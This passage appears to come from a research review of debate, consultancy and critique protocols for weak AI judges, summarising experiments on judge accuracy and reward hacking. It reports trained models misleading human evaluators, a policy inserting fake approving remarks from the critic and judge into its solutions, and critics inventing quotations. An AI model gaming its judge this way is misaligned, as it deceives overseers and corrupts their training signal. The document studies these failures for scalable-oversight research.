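In ensembled consultancy, the judge gives a confidence for each case on its own, and the experimenter averages the two results. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in the correct answer after reading the case for it, and 80% confident in the wrong answer after reading the case for that one. In single consultancy the judge would accept both and be right half the time. The average confidence in the correct answer is (90% + 20%) / 2, or 55%, so the ensembled verdict is right. Comparing two separate scores cancels a judge's leniency in the same way. Averaging raised accuracy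 by 4 percentage points.

Double consultancy raised it by another 3 points. The judge reads the same kind of material but can now compare the two cases directly.

Debate adds 2 more points. This could be because the debaters read each other's openings before writing their second speeches, or because the model has trained against an opponent instead of alone. To separate these explanations, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for single-turn debates and consultancies, in which nobody can reply. Judges were as accurate in one-turn debates as in two-turn debates, so the replies had no measurable effect.

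With only one turn, debate and double consultancy give the judge the same format, and only the models' training differs. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the differences from the final consultant were not statistically significant. The last 2 points therefore seem to come from what the debater learned in training.

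Rebuttal could still be useful despite this result. The debaters may have rebutted each other badly, or the judge may have ignored good rebuttals, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. A stronger debater might write rebuttals that change more verdicts.

Each consultant in double consultancy also received the rival answer and instructions to criticize it, so the texts weren't entirely one-sided. In the planet question, a consultant defending Jupiter would have to argue against Saturn, even without seeing the case for Saturn. A policy that writes a same-policy pair gets no such instruction, so its responses probably contain fewer objections to each other.

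### What assigned sides contribute

The consultants also had to defend opposite answers, so every pair contained one correct answer and one wrong one. Before training the debater against the judge, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which answer it would prefer to defend, to estimate how hard each question was. It chose the correct one on 66% of the questions. The table shows how accurate the judge was on each group.

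| Protocol | Debater prefers the correct answer | Debater prefers the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

If a developer didn't assign sides, and instead sampled two cases from a model that always defended its preferred answer, both cases would argue for the correct answer on 66% of the questions and for a wrong answer on the rest. The judge would then be right 66% of the time, whichever case it chose. Double consultancy, which assigns the sides, raises the judge's accuracy to 75% because the judge can still find the correct answer on most of the questions where the model prefers the wrong one. But assigning sides also adds errors on the easier questions, which the model gets right, because the judge picks the wrong answer on about 18% of them.

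Debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the easier questions but by 3.7 on the harder ones. Training against an opponent may therefore help most when a model's preferred answer is wrong, which is also when two freely sampled responses are likely to share an error.

### What the models learned

Training against the judge raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same period (p < 10⁻⁶), even though training rewarded only persuasion.

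The consultant also became more persuasive. The judge accepted its answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time after. But the judge did not get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in any of the three forms of consultancy.

The models' use of quotations, the only part of a speech that the judge could trust, may explain this. After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a claim without evidence looks weaker beside a claim with evidence, so unsupported claims work less well when there is an opponent.

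They also checked whether the models' persuasiveness carried over to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned to exploit the judge used in its training.

One-turn debate is the closest of these protocols to comparison training. Two copies of a model write without seeing each other's text, and a single verdict on both texts determines their rewards. The result suggests that competing for a verdict can teach a model to give more useful evidence, even when neither copy can reply to the other. This supports treating comparison as a weak form of debate, but only when the two responses give opposing answers. Ordinary RLHF also differs from one-turn debate because it rewards the policy's response without comparing it to a rival text.

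### When the judge can see the whole problem

In a reading test with a hidden story, a second text can help by quoting a passage that the judge hasn't seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

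A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, explains why it agrees or disagrees with the solution. The two then exchange further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also tested shorter versions of both protocols. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other, it sees only the solution and the critic's opening speech.

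They measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score combines precision, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of such solutions that the judge identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

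The original experiment had five pairings of debater and judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post they rewrote in June 2026. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for all eight.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
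| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
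| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 on three of the original five pairings, with no detectable difference on the other two. The gains came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted a solution on 18% of the puzzles in consultancy and 8% in debate.

Elasky and colleagues count two of the mathematics pairings as further gains because debate beat consultancy on both. The gpt-oss result is weaker than it looks, because its judge did as well with the solution alone (0.750) as with debate (0.746). Debate only made up for the proposer's defence, which had lowered the score to 0.682. The labels are also less reliable for this purpose in mathematics, which Elasky and colleagues originally left out because a correct final answer can hide a step that neither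 the proposer nor the critic has justified.

Speeches after the first critique added no measurable benefit. On the three original pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. On the larger Qwen pairing, the single critique used about half as much text as the full debate. But the critic writes its first critique after reading the solution, so that critique is already a reply. The experiment therefore shows a large benefit, on some pairings, from having a critic examine the solution.

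### When a critique helps

Debate helped in the original pairings where the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and where the judge also checked what the critic had written. It did not help in the others.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only sums below n. With three nodes, it treated sums of 3 and 4 as possible, although the minimum is 5. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic brought up the lower bound, the judge constructed a new input on which the program failed.

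The gpt-oss judge behaved differently on another problem. The critic correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

In a sample of its correct verdicts as judge, gpt-oss did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the three pairings where debate helped, the rate was at least 88% in both protocols. Another language model, Claude Opus, classified the transcripts, and no person had checked its classifications.

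The judge may also have copied a better-informed critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's ability to classify solutions, with the judge just accepting its verdicts. They also caution that critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would lower recall even if the judge ignored the critic.

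A test with a stronger judge is consistent with either explanation. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that served as the critic. On code, the score for the solution alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score with a critique stayed at 0.85, so the critique's contribution fell from 0.19 to 0.05. A simpler prompt for the original judge also cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.14 to 0.07, so the size of the gain depends on details of the setup.

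A commenter on the forum post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate only because consultancy makes a judge more agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy also favoured debate, by 8 to 11 percentage points on the three original pairings where debate helped. The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to an adversarial debater, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol is not adversarial. Their results therefore show what a second reading can add when the critic is trying to be accurate, but not what happens when training rewards the critic for winning.

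### Two freely chosen answers

The debate protocol gives the judge text from two speakers, so any second speaker might have helped. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary version of double consultancy on the two Qwen pairings for code. Each consultant wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's. The table compares the judge's macro-F1 with one and two consultants.

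| Debater / judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 (p = 0.24) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 (p = 0.003) |

Adding a second consultant did not detectably help the larger judge, and the smaller judge did worse. Elasky and colleagues explain that a second consultant gives the judge more advocacy but no independent check of either solution. The extra text may also have confused the smaller judge, which has only 4 billion parameters.

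These consultants resemble a same-policy pair more closely than Arnesen and colleagues' consultants do, because they chose their own answers and could make the same mistake. But the judge ruled on each solution separately and could accept or reject both. Its leniency would matter less if it had to choose one, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have ranked the two solutions.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a debate between two proposers, each with its own solution. They abandoned it early because the judge assessed each debater only on its final answer, which gave the debaters no incentive to engage with each other. Separate scores in comparison training likewise give the model no incentive to engage with the competing response.

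### Critiques as an aid to judges

Researchers had already tested a simpler arrangement than debate, in which a human judge reads a single critique and then gives a verdict. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. The models sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were harder to criticise.

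The 2026 experiments continue this work with models as judges and also measure how often a model can recognise errors in an answer from another copy of itself. Based on counts from Elasky and colleagues, the critic rejected 78% of the wrong solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% by Qwen3.5-122B and 49% by Claude Opus 4.6. It rejected 5% or less of the correct solutions in these three pairings, but the smaller Qwen critic rejected 16%.

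False criticisms were more common on code than on the puzzles. In one case, the critic worked through a correct program by hand, forgot to update a variable and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing update, the critic repeated the same calculation. A judge that doesn't run the program can easily believe such a critique.

Saunders's and McAleese's teams tested people, whereas Elasky and colleagues tested only models. The critic and judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment also came from the same model family, so they may have missed the same errors. Another commenter on the forum post suggested using critics from other families. Elasky and colleagues expect shared blind spots to matter, but the post contains no results from tests with such critics.

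### Why the two studies differ

Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy accounted for most of debate's advantage, but Elasky and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding a second consultant. The table lists the differences between the studies that could explain this, and includes a same-policy pair for comparison.

| | Double consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues | Double consultancy, Elasky and colleagues | Single critique, Elasky and colleagues | Same-policy pair |
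|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees all the evidence | No, only quotations | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Answers | Opposite, by assignment | Chosen by each consultant | One, chosen by the proposer | Chosen separately in each response |
| Verdict | Picks one answer | Accepts or rejects each answer | Accepts or rejects the answer | Picks one response |
| Second text examines the first | No | No | Yes | No |

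When the judge can't see the evidence, a second one-sided text can provide new facts. For example, a judge who can't look up how long a planet's day is learns something from a response that gives the length of Jupiter's day. If the judge already has a table of every planet's day length, the same response adds little. A critique can still help by pointing to a row the judge overlooked, just as the critic pointed to the lower bound in the tree problem.

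Assigning sides also guarantees that the second text offers a different answer, whereas two consultants who choose for themselves may choose the same one. The form of the verdict may matter too, since only the first judge had to choose between the answers. No experiment here varies these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

In all of these studies, additional speeches made no measurable difference once the judge had seen a case for each answer or a critique of the only answer. This is encouraging for comparison training, because it suggests that most of the benefit of debate doesn't require many turns. But two responses from the same model won't necessarily include opposing answers or a critique.

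The size of this problem depends on how often the samples disagree. Suppose a judge picks the correct response in 75% of mixed pairs, the accuracy Arnesen and colleagues measured for double consultancy. For the policy with a 30% error rate and even errors, 42% of pairs are mixed, so the judge would raise the share of correct responses from 70% to 80.5%. The policy with concentrated errors has nearly the same error rate, but only 5.6% of its pairs are mixed, so the judge would raise its share from 70.1% to 71.5%. The actual gains may be smaller, because the consultants in the experiment knew which answer they had to argue against.

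A critic can catch an error without seeing a second, different answer. If it rejected 73% of wrong responses, as the larger Qwen critic did on code, it would catch about 22 of the 30 errors in every 100 responses from either policy. It would probably do worse on the concentrated errors, because models are less able to recognise mistakes they make every time.

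## What training against a judge does with and without a critic

A fixed judge can become less accurate during training because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that look right. A second sample protects against this only if it helps the judge reject such answers.

### How RLHF changed human error

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's work from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators saw one piece of work at a time.

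For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of single arguments and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two different models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their work more often and made more mistakes.

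| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, single arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

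The Chatbot Arena reward came from side-by-side comparisons, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. But the users had compared answers from different models to their own questions, and the reward model then scored each answer alone. The experiment also used small models from 2023, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

### Pairs that the judge never compared

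Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used same-policy pairs, but the judge did not compare the two answers. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K:

1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. The same model, acting as judge, accepts or rejects each answer separately, without seeing the correct one.
3. The software pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
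4. Direct preference optimisation makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers to test questions, up from 71.6%. Only 20.2% were correct, compared with 20.9% before. Zhou also kept the original judge fixed on a smaller set of questions, and it accepted 65% of the wrong answers given before training and 89% of those given after. The increase was therefore not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient.

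The pairs contained little information about correctness for training to use. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If each answer had the same 21% chance of being correct, about 70% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. If the model instead got all four answers to a question right or all four wrong, about 96% would.

To check whether the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but used the correct answers to choose the preferred response in each pair. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed, so training on pairs was not in itself the problem. With the judge's own verdicts, acceptance rose by 14 points on the same kind of test while accuracy stayed flat.

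Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, although the model had not trained against them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou also trained a policy against all three judges at once. In one training run, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often. Averaged over three runs, the share that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

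Zhou made the problem easier to see by having the policy answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can be at most the share of wrong answers. When the policy reasoned first and got about 84% of answers right, the gap after training was only about 9 points. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

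When Zhou instructed the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making the judge write its own answer before using the one it had to assess reduced this to 1.2%. A judge that compares answers in this way accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake.

A second sample from the policy can't serve the same purpose here, because it would be wrong about 80% of the time. The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this one could 93% of the time. On harder programming tasks, a smaller judge became easier to fool when it had to write its own solution first. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer reliably alone. Zhou calls the experiment "consultancy-like" and did not test debate.

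### Training on side-by-side verdicts

Alongside their 2026 debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding a policy with direct comparisons. They showed a judge two solutions to a mathematics problem, both sampled from the policy, and gave a reward of 1 to the solution the judge chose and 0 to the other. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it less convincing.

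The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it read one at a time, although both methods used the same number of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues explain that comparison trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Comparison can strongly reward a policy for producing slicker wrong solutions even when the judge already accepts nearly everything. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong solution 95% of the time and a slicker one 99% of the time. If the judge reads them separately, the slicker solution's average reward is only 0.04 higher. If the judge compares them directly, and the log-odds of acceptance act as Bradley-Terry scores, the slicker solution wins 84% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.84 against 0.16 for the other, a difference of 0.68.

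This is the most direct evidence on whether competition between samples prevents judge exploitation, but the test was preliminary. Kenton and colleagues didn't hold out any problems for validation or study the solutions in detail. They also compared the method only with the single-solution baseline, not with debate.

In two other experiments, comparison reportedly reduced reward hacking. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on creative writing. The model wrote a group of responses to each prompt, and one of them, chosen at random, served as the reference. A response earned 1 if a judge model preferred it to the reference and −1 otherwise. They report steadier progress and less reward hacking than with an ordinary reward model.

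But the comparing judge also wrote out criteria and a critique before giving its verdict, while the ordinary reward model produced only a score, so comparison wasn't the only difference between them. Creative writing also has no correct answers to check the judge against.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a better-controlled test on image generation. Training on an image's score made the policy produce darker and darker images. *Pref-GRPO* then kept the same reward model but rewarded each image for the share of other images in its group that it outscored, which greatly reduced the drift.

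Using win rates instead of scores limits the effect of one extreme score. Suppose four images score 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 9. A common training method subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the last image a value of 1.73. The four win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the same calculation gives the last image 1.34. If the last image had scored 90, its win rate would still be 1.

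In that test, the reward model scored each image separately, so the result shows the effect of turning scores into wins, not the effect of showing a judge two images together. Limiting extreme scores can slow a policy that keeps pushing one score higher, but it can't make a judge prefer a correct answer to a slick wrong one.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main experiments used the game in which Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution, and they split the judge's votes. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those in AIME, a mathematics competition. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. In the baseline, the same judge voted on Alice's solution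 without a critique. A third policy trained on verified rewards, which depended on whether its final answer was correct.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones.

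Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If training leads the judge to accept 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29, even though approvals rise from 75 to 94.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

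| Training method | What determines Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The judge's votes on her solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge's votes after reading the solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | Whether her final answer is correct | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and verified rewards. Its stable accuracy may matter more than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer with no correct answers to check against can't tell when the baseline's accuracy has peaked and may keep training well past that point.

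In the baseline, where Bob took no part, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included such comments. One solution to a counting problem gave 128 when the correct answer was 704, then added made-up remarks from Bob and the judge approving the reasoning, and the real judge accepted it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

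Solutions from late in debate training did not contain these fake endorsements, though Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. If a policy uses a trick in nearly every sample, both solutions in a same-policy pair would usually contain it. The judge would then have no clean solution for comparison, but a critic could still point out the trick.

The evidence for debate has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues combined four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and compared them with three baseline runs and one run with verified rewards. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate peaked higher, but caution that this estimate is overconfident because solutions to the same problem are not independent.

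Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could have delayed exploitation even without a useful critic. But debate's accuracy leveled off after about 40% of training and then held steady, so training didn't end before accuracy peaked. A baseline with the same learning rate would better test whether the critic helped.

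### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Training made him behave the same way whether he was told to be honest or to argue as strongly as possible against Alice. Early in training, he often admitted that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were about trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording.

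Kenton and colleagues write in their summary that Bob also used bold text and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject a "catastrophic" flaw. Alice's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. A limit can also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

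They argue that some dishonesty from Bob is acceptable because developers would deploy only the model's first answer, without the debate. Even unfair criticism can improve that answer by forcing Alice to make her solution harder to attack. This works only if the judge's verdicts favour correct solutions on average, and Bob may be able to prevent that.

Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading problems, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge stayed more reliable and her solutions were more accurate. Preliminary tests with the original judge found no benefit from her reply. The earlier finding that extra speeches add little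 may therefore not apply when a model is trained against a weak judge.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems with either a critic or a consultancy baseline. Wells and colleagues gave the model only 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn. According to Kenton and colleagues, they probably restricted its reasoning because it had already largely mastered the problems.

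With a weak judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy but less accurate ones than verified rewards. With a stronger judge, there was no clear difference. The comparison used one training run per method, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

Their critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then called it incorrect in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected correct solutions more and more often, but the solutions kept getting more accurate.

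This is possible because training depends on which solutions get more reward, not on whether most verdicts are right. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of the correct solutions and 95% of the wrong ones. Only 35% of the verdicts are right, but correct solutions still get an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so training favours correct solutions.

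Wells and colleagues also found it hard to get useful disagreement when both debaters wrote their own solutions. They often produced essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued over minor details. Two samples in comparison training are likely to have the same problem.

### Comparing samples in the optimiser

Many reinforcement-learning methods compare samples even when the judge doesn't. Jia and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

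Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four solutions get rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, the average is 0.75, so training makes the first less likely and the last more likely.

Wells and colleagues used a similar method that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They compared solutions only with solutions, and critiques only with critiques. If critics win 90% of the time, the average reward across both roles is 0.5. Against that average, most critiques would look good and most solutions bad, whatever their quality. Using separate averages, 0.9 for critiques and 0.1 for solutions, avoids this.

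This comparison isn't a debate, because it happens after the judge has assigned the rewards and can't correct a wrong verdict. The optimiser uses only the rewards, so if four solutions are all wrong and the judge gives the slicker ones higher rewards, training favours the slickest. Developers subtract the average reward to reduce noise in training, and they do this even when a program checks the answers instead of a judge.

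### Selecting the best sample

Best-of-N selection, which Khan and colleagues used to make debaters more persuasive, lets researchers study the same pressure with less compute. The software keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, so the samples compete, but the model isn't trained.

Zhou tested this on programming problems with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points but the share of working programs rose only from 27% to 29%, so even this much competition between samples mostly selected for persuasiveness.

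Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment extended best-of-N selection to debate in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. After reading a critique, a weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. In some tests, the solver also wrote 20 replies to each critique.

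Suppose a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in the pool of 50. If the software draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance that it selects this solution is:

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% with n = 1. Gould and colleagues applied the same formula to the critic, but reversed the ranking to favour critiques that lower the judge's estimate. They could then strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

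Without a critic, stronger selection made the judge more confident in the programs but made the programs less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Comparing samples can therefore help when the judge is good enough at recognising correct ones.

Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to the benefit of ordinary critiques. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Giving the solver more room to think didn't account for the gains on programs and puzzles, but on the proofs it helped more than debate did.

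These results suggest that a critic can help even if it isn't trained against the solver. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite because debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline in their preliminary runs. This may be because training can teach a solver tricks that work across many questions, which an untrained critic may not learn to counter. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce this learning across questions.

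Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also used only 28 questions in their main tests, switched off Claude's reasoning to save money, and got estimates too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, trains one policy on side-by-side verdicts and another through debate with equal compute. Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds of training, but they tested side-by-side verdicts only in preliminary runs and on a different split of the data. Wells and colleagues trained with a critic but compared that with consultancy, and Gould and colleagues did no training.

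The missing experiment would start from one policy, use one fixed judge and train on problems with known answers. It could separate the effect of comparison from the effect of criticism with four versions:

| Version | What the policy writes | What the judge reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | Solutions | One solution | Accept or reject |
| Same-policy pair | Solutions | Two solutions | Choose one |
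| Single solution with critic | Solutions and critiques | One solution and a critique | Accept or reject |
| Pair with critiques | Solutions and critiques | Two solutions and a critique of each | Choose one |

Comparing the first two versions would show what a second solution adds. In the fourth version, each side would read the other's solution before criticising it, and comparing this version with the second would show what criticism adds to a pair. A policy trained on verified rewards would show how much improvement was possible.

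A comparison at equal compute would have to count the policy's hidden reasoning as well as the text the judge reads. Critiques use part of that budget, so the versions without them could train on more solutions. The researchers would also need to tune the learning rate separately for each version and train well past peak accuracy, because a short run might end before the policy starts to exploit the judge.

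For the paired versions, researchers should track both the share of mixed pairs, where one solution is correct and the other is wrong, and how often the judge chooses the correct solution in them. If mixed pairs become rare but the judge still usually chooses correctly, shared errors are limiting progress. If the judge increasingly chooses the wrong solution in mixed pairs, the policy is learning to exploit the judge. More varied samples could help with shared errors, but they wouldn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge.
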